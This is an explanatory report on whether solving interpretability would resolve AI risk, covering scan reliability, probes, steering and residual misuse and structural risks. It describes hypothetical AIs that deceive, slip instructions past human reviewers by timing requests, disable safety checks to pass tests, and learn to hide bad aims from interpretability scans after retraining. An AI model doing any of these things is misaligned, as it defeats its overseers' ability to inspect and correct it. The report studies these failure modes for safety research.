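# Would solving interpretability resolve AI risk, or would social and institutional risks remain?

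## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, with the aim of explaining and predicting its behaviour. Concern about AI safety motivates much of this work, because a developer who could understand a model's computations would no longer have to judge it only by its behaviour in tests. Researchers disagree about how much this understanding would reduce the risk from advanced AI. Part of that risk comes from the models themselves, and part comes from the people who use them and from the companies and governments that decide what to build, how fast and under what checks. Interpretability alone will not remove the risk that comes from these people and institutions.

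The question came up in a sharp form in October 2026. On 15 October Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks are far more readable than his field had believed. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), reported that he labelled it a working hypothesis and that a technical paper was still to come. Some readers did not wait for it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the result "news so good even Eliezer will have to lower his pdoom", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *I Can See Everything* (2026), his review of the essay. (Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, and p(doom) is slang for a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

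Roon infers that being able to read the models makes catastrophe less likely. This holds to the extent that the danger comes from being unable to read them. That extent depends on what reading a model means and which dangers one counts.

### Why a trained network is opaque

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Amodei says AI systems are grown more than they are built, a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah.

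A language model consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts billions of them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but not what the weights end up computing, and nobody records that during training.

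A researcher can record every neuron in a network, silence or stimulate any of them, and run the network on any input, which is far more access than a neuroscientist has to a living brain. But the recordings are hard to interpret. The record of a model answering one question is a very long list of numbers, with no labels to show which ones stand for Texas, for example.

Amodei uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as an illustration. A capable model answers "Austin". A black-box test, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can establish that the answer is right but cannot easily establish how the model reached it. The model might have derived the answer in two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might simply have learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together. The difference hardly matters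 for a geography question, but it matters a good deal when the question is whether a model behaves well because of its goals or because it has detected that it is being tested.

### Features and superposition

The obvious place to look for Texas is a single neuron, and researchers who studied image models before 2020 had some success with this approach. They found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and showed that a car neuron drew on wheel neurons firing in the lower part of the picture. Other neurons made no apparent sense. The best-known example, in Google's 2014 image-recognition model InceptionV1, fired for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, which means "having several meanings". When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found that the great majority of neurons were polysemantic.

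The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 means "dog", A at 1 and B at 0.5 means "apple", and so on around a pentagon, so that two neurons hold five concepts. When "dog" and "heart" occur together, the result may look like "apple". But if most concepts rarely occur at the same time, these collisions do little harm, and the network can store many more concepts.

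On this view, researchers should look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that stand for something a person can name. A feature may be spread over many neurons, and each neuron may take part in many features. If x is the list of all the neurons' activity at some point in the model, the hypothesis is that x is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength, and that nearly all the strengths are zero for any given word.

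In his essay, Cammarata disputes the evidence for this account. He reexamined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it responds to a V shape found in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics, 2026) notes that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V. He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of things developed similarly, starting with one pattern and adding related ones during training. If he is right, researchers can study neurons more or less as they find them, without the untangling that superposition would require. The dispute therefore matters much more for how hard a model is to read than for what a developer could do with it afterwards.

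### Tools for reading and changing a model

The usual tool for untangling is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes the activity x and re-describes it as a much longer list of strengths f, from which it then rebuilds an approximation x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a candidate feature direction. In its common form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

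The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Afterwards a person, or more often another AI model, proposes a name for each feature by looking at the passages on which it is strong.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to extract many readable features from a language model with only one layer. Anthropic later mapped more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case those features would cover 3 percent or less of the total. The method also never reconstructs the model's activity exactly, so some of that activity remains undescribed. The features can change when a researcher repeats the training from a different random start, which Barez,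 Wu and colleagues (2026) list among the method's failure modes in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers look beyond individual features to circuits, which are groups of features connected so that activity in some produces activity in others. In the Dallas case, a "located within" circuit leads from the "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin", so the model does take the intermediate step. According to Amodei, his company had traced only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

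A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that a researcher trains to detect one property from a model's internal activity. To build one for Texas, the researcher records the activity x on several hundred sentences about Texas and several hundred about other places, then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for the first group and low for the second. The same method works for "this statement is false" or "this is a test", given suitable examples. The researcher doesn't need a theory of how the model works. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, and the network may not use it.

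Steering goes beyond reading a model's internal activity to changing it. The researcher adds or subtracts a pattern while the model runs. For one day in 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature turned up. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, explains that the company added the feature to the model's representation of every word, and the model mentioned the bridge in every reply, whatever the user had asked. Steering also lets researchers check an explanation. If the Dallas circuit is real, suppressing "Texas" and adding "California" should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

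### Three grades of success

People say that interpretability might be "solved" or "cracked", and they mean at least three different achievements by it.

*Occasional detection* means having tools that sometimes find a flaw in a model. Such tools exist. In an exercise run by Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Some of the teams that found it made good use of interpretability tools. Finding a flaw this way is valuable, but finding none is very weak evidence that the model has no flaws.

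*Reliable detection* means tools that find most flaws most of the time. Amodei's essay aims at this. He wants something like a medical scan, a checkup with a high probability of catching tendencies to deceive or to seek power along with much else, and he set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. (He was more cautious about when a sophisticated scan would work on very advanced AI, and gave five to ten years.)

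A *complete account* would explain everything the model computes, leaving out nothing that could matter. Barez and colleagues call research with this aim "ambitious" interpretability and distinguish it from "pragmatic" interpretability, which seeks whatever helps with a particular safety task. Naming every neuron would not give a complete account, because a neuron's role can depend on what else is active, and there are vastly more such combinations than neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives a deliberately silly example in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026): a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also serve a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a representation of socks.

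An invented example shows how much these differ. A developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim, then scans it with a tool that never raises false alarms and finds nothing. If the tool catches 30 percent of such aims, the chance falls to about 15 percent. If it catches 90 percent, the chance falls to about 2.4 percent. A complete account would bring it to zero, provided that somebody can recognise a dangerous aim on seeing it. Even the 2.4 percent figure is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the missed aims are a random sample, and a model that deceives may be exactly the kind that a scan misses.

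People often use "solved" without noticing which of these grades they mean. Some readers Mowshowitz describes took Cammarata's essay to mean that interpretability was "all but solved", based on a preliminary audit in which most neurons seemed to have one main function. The audit is evidence of better tools, and perhaps of a path to reliable detection, but it falls far short of a complete account. An argument that AI risk would disappear if models were no longer opaque usually needs something close to a complete account.

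### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Writers on AI governance commonly sort the risks by where the fault lies. An accident is harm that nobody wanted, from a system that did not work as its developers intended. The most discussed kind of accident is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, developers reward a coding model for passing tests, and the model learns a general habit of making tests pass by any means. It later disables a safety check because the check would keep it from getting a good score.

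Misuse is harm people do by using a working model for harmful ends. For example, a user who wants to make a biological weapon might find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, and obtain instructions the developer meant to withhold. An operator who owns the model can also misuse it, without needing a jailbreak.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from the way AI changes incentives and power, even without a faulty model or a malicious user. For example, thousands of firms might each replace staff with AI systems that work as advertised. Each decision is lawful and sensible for the firm, but together they could leave most people with little income from work and little bargaining power. The usual comparison is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl and climate change, though it is hard to name anyone who should have acted differently.

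The categories describe causes, and one event can have causes from several categories. For example, two companies in a close race may each cut their testing short, although each would rather that both took longer. If a misaligned model then goes unnoticed, the event is an accident with a structural cause. A fast and reliable interpretability scan would have helped, but it would not have removed the whole risk.

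### The sufficiency claim and its denial

The sufficiency claim holds that technical safety progress is enough to manage AI risk. Its serious version accepts that misuse and structural risk are real, but holds that the worst outcomes, in which humanity permanently loses control, would mostly come from models whose aims nobody could see. On this view, reliable interpretability would expose those aims before release. It would also greatly reduce misuse, because developers who could see how jailbreaks work inside a model might block them as a class instead of discovering them one at a time, as they do today. It would help institutions act, too. Amodei observes that opacity makes it hard to produce decisive evidence of danger, so some people find the theoretical arguments compelling and others find them laughable. If both groups saw the same scan of a deceptive model, the claim goes, they would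 agree on what to do far more easily. The remaining problems would be like those societies have faced with earlier technologies, and societies would have trustworthy AI to help with them.

Hardly anyone claims outright that solving interpretability would resolve AI risk. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, comes close in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), where he imagines developers switching off the parts of a model that cheat and deceive, and watching deployed models through a near-perfect brain scan. He concludes that "many" of the hardest problems in AI safety would then be solved or much closer to it, though he does not claim this for all of them. Amodei asks for transparency laws and export controls on chips alongside interpretability research.

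Those who deny the claim can accept all of its technical hopes, even that each leading company will have a complete account of its models tomorrow. A model that does exactly what its operator wants is safe only if the operator wants something acceptable. The knowledge that lets a developer remove a model's deception would also let a government remove its refusals to help with repression. Somebody also has to run the scans, believe the results, disclose them and accept the safety tax, which is the extra cost or delay of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one, and a rival may refuse to. Technical success could even increase the residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain if models could be read completely. Amodei points out that opacity now keeps AI out of some high-stakes work, and in mortgage lending the law requires decisions that a lender can explain. Readable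 models would be used for such work, and structural harms grow with the amount of work that AI does.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how companies and governments behave, more than about how models work internally. If a company releases a dangerous model because it cannot tell that the model is dangerous, better interpretability would give it the information it lacks. But a company that releases the model because it fears a competitor will release one first would still face the same choice, though it would understand the risk better.

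## What a complete reading of a model would settle

In April 2025, Dario Amodei made the best-known argument that AI risk comes largely from missing information. He argues that many of the dangers people associate with generative AI follow from opacity, and would be much easier to address if developers could interpret their models. This is a weaker claim than saying the dangers would disappear.

### The risks Amodei traces to opacity

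The main risk a complete reading would address is misalignment. A developer who cannot see how a model arrives at its actions cannot rule out harmful ones in advance. Testing the model's behavior is a weak substitute when the suspected fault is deception, because a deceptive model would try to pass the test. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may reveal something but should not be relied on.

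Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. Amodei hopes that developers who could look inside a model would be able to block jailbreaks as a class and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. A model that refuses every question about a pathogen may or may not know the answers, and the two cases call for different precautions. In a footnote, he limits the argument to models that customers reach through the developer's servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards. Interpretability would then help only if the developer had used it to remove the dangerous knowledge before release.

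The third risk is that people will not act on a danger they have no good evidence for. In April 2025 Amodei saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic conditions, only experiments with somewhat artificial training and some behaviour that looked vaguely like cheating on tests. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of a "smoking gun". He doubts that companies would slow down without such evidence, even within democracies, because so much money is at stake. He thinks a slowdown would be "just barely possible" with truly compelling evidence, though that depends on whether evidence from inside a model persuades people outside the field.

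He also worried that interpretability would come too late. Even if Anthropic met his 2027 goal for reliable detection, he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. His two requests to governments are meant to help interpretability mature in time. The transparency law would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want the law to require scans, because the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to say what a law should demand. The export controls would limit China's access to chips, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could "spend" on getting interpretability to work. If the United States and China reached powerful AI together, he expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible.

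Besides a complete reading of a model, Amodei's case therefore requires companies to disclose what they find and governments to gain a lead and then give some of it up.

He sees a technical gap too. Even researchers who knew every concept and circuit in a model would still have to use that knowledge to make the model safe. He extends his medical scan comparison to treatment, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Similarly, a developer has to detect a bad aim in a model, predict what the model will do in untested situations, correct the aim, and confirm that the correction worked.

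### Detecting a bad aim

The most obvious plan is to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones, which researchers call enumerative safety. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, criticised this plan in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). A feature that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. The danger lies in how features combine, just as a chemist can learn little from a list of a substance's atoms about whether it is dangerous. Safety researchers worry about high-level abilities such as hacking, or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Segerie expects situational awareness to consist largely of harmless parts, such as the date, the location and what the current user needs, and removing those parts would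 make the product worse.

Circuits help with part of this. A researcher who can see what a gun feature feeds into can tell whether the model is describing a photograph or planning a purchase. Segerie replies that this is the same plan with circuits in place of features. That seems to dismiss circuits too quickly, because they show how a model uses a concept, which a list of features does not, though the researcher still has to find every circuit that matters.

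A dangerous model may also have no plan yet for a scan to find. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, on a factory-cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle because it has never been in one. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but may still take the chance when it comes. To catch this, a scan would have to reveal how the model is disposed to act as well as what it is currently computing.

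Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he argued against that view. Interpretability is appealing because a clever model can easily fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda thinks this argument holds black-box tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain, besides some clean structure, a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. A researcher who finds no deception circuit cannot tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Nanda asks whether one would need to understand 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent of the model before the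 negative result meant anything.

The problem is worse when researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar tools, which replace part of a network with a more readable approximation. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations. Finding no deception circuit in the approximation therefore doesn't establish that the original has none. They want researchers to report results narrowly, for example that they found no deception circuit among the top 10 percent of components by estimated influence, rather than that the model has none.

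Cryptography suggests an even harder limit. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that somebody could in principle construct a fairly small deceptive AI, perhaps the size of GPT-3, whose deception would be impossible to find. But it argues that training produces only programs that a gradual learning process can reach, and that these are unlikely to be as scrambled as a good cipher. This is a fair answer to the claim that mathematics has already ruled out reliable detection, though it doesn't show how to detect deception.

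An invented example that allows for false alarms shows more exactly what a clean scan is worth. A developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is deceptive, and has a scan that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest models. If c is the share of deceptive models that the scan catches, the chance that a model is deceptive after a clean scan is

0.10 × (1 − c) ÷ [0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × 0.99].

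Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be deceptive and 900 honest. If the scan catches 95 percent of deceptive models, it flags 95 of them and 9 honest ones. Of the 896 that pass, 5 are deceptive, or about 0.6 percent. If it catches 50 percent, 941 models pass and 50 of them are deceptive, or about 5.3 percent. The weaker scan only about halves the developer's original estimate of 10 percent.

About 91 percent of the models that the better scan flags are deceptive, as are about 85 percent of those the weaker scan flags. So a mediocre scan can be good at exposing a bad model but poor at clearing a good one. This fits Nanda's view, since he is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. He tentatively suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. For a clean result to lower the developer's probability of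 deception from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the scan would have to catch about 99.1 percent of deceptive models.

The developer doesn't know the catch rate, however. To measure it, researchers need models that they already know are deceptive, most of which they have to make themselves. Suppose they make 20 and the scan catches all of them. A scan that catches only 86 percent of deceptive models would still do this about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't show that the catch rate is at least 95 percent. To show that, the scan would have to catch about 60 out of 60. Even then, researchers would know the catch rate only for deception they had planted, and would have to assume that deception that arises on its own looks similar inside the model.

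Tools that only sometimes detect bad aims are thus still worth having. A developer who wants to release a model because a scan found no bad aims needs reliable detection and some way of knowing that it is reliable. Only a complete account of the model could show that it has no bad aims.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Developers want to know what a model will do after release, in circumstances not covered in testing. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, explained why they might not be able to learn this from a list of the model's parts. He calls the problem deep deceptiveness and illustrates it with a story he describes as fanciful.

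An AI is designing a microscopic machine and sends experiments to a laboratory that humans run. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it drops any thought that resembles deceiving them. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause long delays. The delays happen because people stop to review the instructions, but the AI drops any thought of avoiding review. It has also learned, on harmless tasks, a general habit of restating difficult problems in abstract form and solving them there. It represents the laboratory, the staff and their working habits as a network of points and weighted links, then searches for the route with the least delay. The answer is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen or so small requests before the large one. This gets the instructions past the reviewers, and the training against deception doesn't prevent it because no step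 in the AI's reasoning resembled deception.

Every habit the AI used was useful and innocent. The combination was deceptive because of a fact about the world, that the AI could reach its local goal faster if nobody checked its work. Segerie cites the argument against enumerative safety because a system can deceive people even if no single part of it is dangerous.

Soares does not think the problem is insoluble. He thinks developers would have to understand the AI well enough to notice when harmless patterns begin to combine in a bad direction, and he imagines a large team of competent people reviewing each new kind of combination as it appears. Someone would have to keep reading the model and judging what they saw while it worked, because one complete reading before release would not be enough.

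A model's behaviour also depends partly on things outside it. One of Segerie's examples is a system that follows recipes from a book. Researchers who understood the system perfectly would still have to read the book to know what it will cook. An AI agent that takes in web pages and messages from other agents is much like this system.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes the best case that deep understanding would still help with prediction. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares two ways of finding a fault in software. A programmer can make the program print a few values as it runs, guess what they mean and try again. Or the programmer can use a debugger to inspect the running program directly, and often discover at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks safety techniques that work for unknown reasons are brittle, because nobody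 can tell when they will stop working. If developers understood why a technique worked, it would be more likely to keep working on later systems, or they would at least have some warning before it failed. This matters because Gao expects the first AI with general human-level ability to be very different from current models.

The argument is sound if the explanation is right. Unlike a list of test results, an explanation can cover cases that nobody has tested. But researchers have found it hard to ensure that an explanation is right, even for toy networks. Barez and colleagues describe an example involving small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete, though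 each had looked careful and rigorous.

A reader of Gao's essay objected that full understanding is out of reach because models absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. Answering even one question about a model with certainty is nearly as hard, because it requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. Gao had already conceded that full understanding might be impossible, and he defends the attempt as a gamble with a very large potential benefit. If the attempt fails, developers will still be able to predict some behaviour, but they will not know in advance where their predictions stop being reliable. Predicting behaviour in general requires a nearly complete account of the model and knowledge of the surroundings in which it will act.

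### Correcting the aim

A developer who finds a bad goal in a model can try to edit it out, retrain the model or abandon it. Segerie, though sceptical, thinks one form of editing is promising. If a model stores its goal in an identifiable place and pursues it with general machinery, developers might be able to replace the goal without understanding the rest. This would require much less than a complete account of the model, but nobody knows whether advanced models will be organised this way.

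Editing can also fail without any sign. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report stating that researchers have completely removed a deception circuit, when a backup pathway has emerged to do the same job. Similarly, a steering pattern that suppresses toxic language on a standard test set may do nothing about new slang or mixed-language text, and the system does not raise an error when the pattern stops working.

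Training again is no better unless the developer knows what went wrong. Segerie quotes Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI safety, who contrasts retraining with tossing a coin. Someone who wants heads and gets tails can toss again, but a second training run with the same methods will probably produce the same fault. Segerie also quotes Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who finds it hard to see how auditing a finished model leads to a good outcome. He argues that a safe model would have been fine without the audit, while a dangerous one would be held back by the careful developer, only for somebody else to destroy the world using the same approach without the tools or the care. This is too pessimistic if the developer can repair the fault and share the repair with others. Even so, much of the benefit of detecting a fault depends on the correction that follows and on what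 rival developers do in the meantime.

Correcting a model also requires deciding what it should value. Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher who understands the circuits behind a model's refusals can audit and alter them, but that this understanding does not show what the model should value. Suppose a complete account reveals that a model has exactly one aim, to carry out any lawful instruction from the company that operates it. The model hides nothing and would behave the same way if nobody were watching. Whether that aim is good depends on what the company will ask for, what the law permits, and whether a model should ever refuse its operator. People will disagree about these questions even when they have the full account, because their disagreement is not about the model.

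Segerie makes the same point with nuclear weapons, which remain dangerous even though physicists understand them thoroughly. He estimates that at least half of the risks on a list by the Center for AI Safety do not directly involve deception or interpretability, and he concludes that coordination between developers and between countries matters more. He claims that humanity would survive with enough coordination, but that no level of interpretability would guarantee this. His examples support the claim about interpretability, but the claim about coordination is less secure. Perfectly coordinated developers and countries could agree not to build dangerous systems, but if they ever wanted to build a powerful one, they would still have to find out whether it was safe.

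To repair a known fault, developers may only need to detect it reliably and understand one part of the model well. But even a complete understanding of the model would not settle which aims they should give it.

### Confirming the correction

The second scan, after the treatment, is easy to ruin. Amodei compares it to the test set in ordinary machine learning, the examples that researchers keep out of training. If those examples get into the training, a high score no longer means much. He wants interpretability to serve as this kind of test for alignment, so developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scan reveals, since that might teach the model to look aligned from inside. They should also avoid consulting the scan too often during one training run, because each adjustment they make in response leaks a little information about the test into the training, though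 much more slowly than training on the scan itself would.

The invented scan can show the size of the effect. With a catch rate of 95 percent, it flagged 95 of the 100 deceptive models and missed 5. Suppose the developer retrains every flagged model until it passes the scan. For the sake of the example, assume this removes the bad aim in 70 percent of the flagged deceptive models and only hides it from the scan in the other 30 percent, which is a guess. All 1,000 models now pass, and 33 or 34 of them are deceptive. Without any change to the scan, the chance that a model that passes is deceptive has risen from about 0.6 percent to about 3.4 percent.

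Barez and colleagues think capable models might learn to resist inspection in this way, for instance by spreading a computation over many components, and that this could lead to an arms race between models and tools with no clear end. Supporters of the ambitious programme reply that deeper understanding should be less vulnerable to this. A comment under Gao's essay argues that a developer who knows the cause of a fault can fix it directly instead of adjusting the model until the warning sign disappears. That is plausible, but confirmation then depends on the complete account again. Without that account, confirmation requires detection that stays reliable after the developer has acted on it, which depends on the developer's restraint as much as on the tool. A company that is late with a release has an obvious reason to retrain and rescan the model one more time.

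### Full understanding or several partial checks

Nanda expects neither interpretability nor black-box testing to become highly reliable for systems much smarter than people, so he would use both in layers. A probe that needs little compute could monitor everything a model does and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it flags something. Steering could make a model treat a test as real use, so that developers learn more from its behaviour. When a model does something strange, such as leaving a security hole in important code, researchers could use interpretability to find possible explanations, then check them by other means. He is thinking mainly of the first very powerful systems, which he expects to be far easier to control than later ones.

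Layers help to the extent that they fail on different models. The weaker scan in the example catches half of the deceptive models. Suppose a behavioural test also catches half, with the same 1 percent false-alarm rate. If their misses are independent, 25 of the 100 deceptive models get past both, and the chance that a model with two clean results is deceptive is about 2.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent after the scan alone. If both miss the same models, the second test adds nothing. Models that detect they are being examined and behave accordingly could make both tests miss the same models, which is why Nanda values interpretability even where it is no more accurate than the alternatives, provided it makes different errors.

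Segerie has moved part of the way towards the optimists. In a later review of his critique, he said that sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected, and that he might have been wrong to call enumerative safety doomed. He also said it was a little too strong to call auditing deception with interpretability "out of reach". But he maintained that the first major audits of deception had come from studies of behaviour, and that the autoencoders captured only about 65 percent of the variation in a model's activity, so a model run on that part alone would perform very poorly. He still thought that solving interpretability would leave humanity in danger.

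Gao thinks it is too early to settle for layers of partial checks, and cites the field's progress since 2022. That year, researchers explained how a small language model decides which of two names should complete a sentence. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, and left out a large part of the network. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison somewhat favours the new work, because his team trained new networks to be readable instead of interpreting an existing one. He also acknowledges that every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of explanation that researchers have devised. His hoped-for milestone is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018.

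Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned to the pragmatic approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such work takes the extra effort of looking inside a model while competing with black-box methods that don't require it, so the projects that survive are the ones that improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* (2026) traces the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal. The steps from detection to confirmation suggest a goal each camp could aim for. Partial tools used in layers can catch a fair number of bad aims in the models that companies are building now. If developers want to predict what a very different system will do, or trust a clean scan after retraining the model, they need the understanding that Gao is after, which they do not have.

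### Risks that interpretability adds

Better tools can also make matters worse, most directly by making people overconfident. Segerie recalls spending five hours on the inner workings of a small model and coming away feeling that he understood far more than he did. In a company, the same mistake affects which models it releases. If the developer in the example believes that its scan catches 95 percent of deceptive models when it catches only 50 percent, it will estimate the remaining risk at 0.6 percent when the true figure is more than nine times as high. It might then release a model that it would have held back without a scan. Segerie also worries that interpretability supports the idea that people must build dangerous systems and then make them safe, when they could choose not to build them.

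Interpretability could also speed up capability gains, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists among the risks. Researchers who understand how a network works can often build a better one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts this in the field's favour. Its examples include the discovery of induction heads, small circuits that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, which led to improvements in a rival type of architecture. Segerie argued in 2023 that such uses would outpace the safety uses, because capability gains are much easier to measure than safety gains. He has since said he was probably wrong, as interpretability had not noticeably boosted capabilities. But that record comes from partial tools. He had also warned that a full translation of a model like GPT-4 into readable code would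 reveal many new ways to optimise it and might let AI systems improve themselves. The risk could therefore grow as the field approaches the complete account its most ambitious members want.

Barez and colleagues note that knowing how a safeguard works inside a model helps both people who want to strengthen it and people who want to get around it.

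## Risks that remain when models do what their operators want

Even if every developer fully understood its models, and every model reliably did what its operator wanted, some harms would remain. An operator is whoever controls a model and sets its instructions, which could be a company, an army or one person with a rented server. The remaining harms would come from what operators want or permit, and from the combined effect of many operators each getting what they asked for.

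### Amodei's five classes of risk

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses the dangers of AI in a similar order, setting each one aside before turning to the next. He published the essay on 26 January 2026, nine months after his essay on interpretability. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies matter more here too, because they show which dangers Amodei expects interpretability to reduce.

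In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027. He thinks a national security adviser would have five things to worry about.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Main defences Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems act against people on aims of their own | Training in good character, interpretability, monitoring and disclosure, transparency laws |
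| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist or disturbed individual gets expert help with a weapon | Filters on dangerous output, legislation, defences against biological attack |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI to dominate everyone else | Chip export controls, AI for the defence of democracies, legal limits on its use at home, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | AI replaces workers and concentrates wealth | Better data on job losses, choices by employers, philanthropy, progressive taxation |
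| Indirect effects | Very fast change harms society in ways nobody foresaw | Help from AI systems that people can trust |

He lists interpretability as a defence only against autonomy risks, his term for roughly what this report calls misalignment. It is especially valuable there because researchers could in principle deduce what a model would do in situations they cannot test. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that is about to fail. But he presents it as one of four defences even against autonomy risks, and he is most worried about society-wide rules and the least responsible companies.

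Amodei says Anthropic has begun using interpretability to improve its safeguards, which might also help against misuse. In the 2025 essay, he hoped it would let developers block jailbreaks as a class. In the later essay's discussion of biological weapons, he relies instead on classifiers, separate systems that check a model's output and block dangerous material.

### Misuse by people with ordinary abilities

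Killing a very large number of people requires both motive and ability, which Amodei thinks rarely occur together. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a career to lose. Even the exceptions have fallen short of killing on that scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members included a trained virologist, tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola before it killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

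Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing ability. He worries less about single facts, such as the genome of a virus, than about patient help over weeks or months, like the help a support technician gives a customer who can't get a computer to work. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. These are Anthropic's estimates about its own products, and Amodei qualifies them with "perhaps".

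When few people have the motive for such an attack, the risk depends heavily on how many people can carry one out. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in the world can do so, and each has an independent chance of one in 10 million per year of doing it. The chance of at least one attack in a given year is about 0.01 percent. If AI gives the same ability to a million people with the same motives, the chance rises to about 9.5 percent.

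Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would benefit most from such help may never use it. Most disturbed people lack the patience for a project that takes months, and a biological attack is likely to infect the attacker. He thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become feasible, but he doesn't want to rely on this because the motive only has to arise once.

Perfect obedience to operators would remove part of the risk of misuse. Jailbreaks would stop working, because they get a model to do something its operator forbids. An attacker would then have to become an operator by downloading a model with published weights, stealing one, or renting one from a company that imposes no restrictions. The model would obey the attacker as reliably as it would obey any other operator.

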